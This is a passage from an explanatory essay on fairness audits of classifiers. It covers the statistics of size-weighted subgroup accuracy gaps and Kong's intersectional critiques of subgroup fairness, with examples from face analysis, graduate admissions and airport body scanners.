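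Weighting the gap by subgroup size also discourages collecting more data on a subgroup that does badly. In one example, a subgroup has 15% accuracy, and collecting more of its records raises the weighted gap from 0.007 to 0.14. With any limit between those values, the classifier would pass before the collection and fail after it.

Their experiments show the same pattern, but arithmetic makes it almost inevitable. Using 100% of a small subgroup's records instead of 10% multiplies its share of the dataset by nearly ten, so the weighted gap rises unless the raw gap shrinks by about the same factor. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, weighted gaps hardly changed on Adult and tended to fall on three other datasets. The incentive is therefore only against collecting extra records from a minority. An auditor could remove this incentive by taking each subgroup's share from a census instead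 of the dataset.

The case for size weighting is statistical. In a dataset of $n$ people, a subgroup with share $\alpha$ has about $\alpha n$ members. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, the standard errors are roughly

$$\text{gap: } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}, \qquad \text{weighted gap: } \alpha\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 people and an overall accuracy of 85%, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points for a subgroup of ten, but the standard error of the weighted gap is at most 0.36 points for a subgroup of any size. This is why Kearns and colleagues can promise reliable estimates for a huge family of subgroups at once. Ferrara and colleagues say that the weighting partly compensates for unequal group sizes, and that the auditor still has to pick a limit.

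However, sampling error alone would justify multiplying the gap by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ rather than $\alpha$, since that gives every subgroup the same standard error. A subgroup 100 times smaller than another could then have a gap ten times as large. Multiplying by $\alpha$ allows a gap 100 times as large, which relaxes the standard for small groups far more than sampling error justifies. Weighting by size is still a sensible way to count extra mistakes when a developer is deciding what to fix first. An unweighted gap with an uncertainty interval is better for judging fairness, because it keeps the standard separate from the uncertainty.

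### What finer subgroups can miss

Kong rejects the idea that a classifier becomes fair by producing equal statistics across ever finer subgroups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe how racism and sexism combine in the lives of black women. Kong argues that computer scientists have reduced intersectionality to combinations of attributes and overlooked the oppression. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) also argues that papers on AI fairness often mistake subgroup fairness for intersectionality.

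An audit of a face analysis classifier can show that it does worst on darker-skinned women, and a developer may trace this to a shortage of photographs of them. Kong attributes the shortage partly to the assumptions of the low-paid workers who collect images and to the lack of black women among the engineers who might have noticed it. A developer who only adds photographs leaves these conditions in place, so the next dataset may be faulty too. This is a good reason to look beyond the audit, but audits are still useful, and Kong's own evidence includes the error rates in *Gender Shades*.

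Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of subgroups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, most of them empty, and dividing people further eventually leaves single individuals. If the auditor stops earlier, the stopping point is arbitrary, and keeping only the groups with enough records excludes people who are missing from the data because of discrimination. The first half of the dilemma is less of a problem for an audit that looks for badly served groups than for a demand for equality among all groups, since the auditor can report a serious problem without checking every combination. The second half is harder to answer, because whether a group has enough records to measure doesn't settle whether it deserves protection.

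Kong's last objection is that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which very few black women hold doctorates. Admitting a third of each group would mean ten men and one woman, which would preserve the imbalance. Kong thinks that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women. This is an objection to equal selection rates more than to equal accuracy. A classifier could be equally accurate for both groups, and the university could still give extra weight to applicants from the underrepresented one.

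She therefore distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an existing algorithm, from strong fairness, which means using algorithms to reduce injustice. A tool that predicts reoffending can have equal error rates across groups whether it is meant to keep people in jail or to identify those who need help with housing, addiction or work. Strong fairness would involve asking which of these purposes it serves.

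Some people do not appear in the audit's categories. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans researcher who describes going through airport body scanners. The operator has to select "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as a possible threat under either setting. An audit of the scanner's records by race and sex could not identify nonbinary travellers as the worst subgroup, because the scanner records each of them as male or female.
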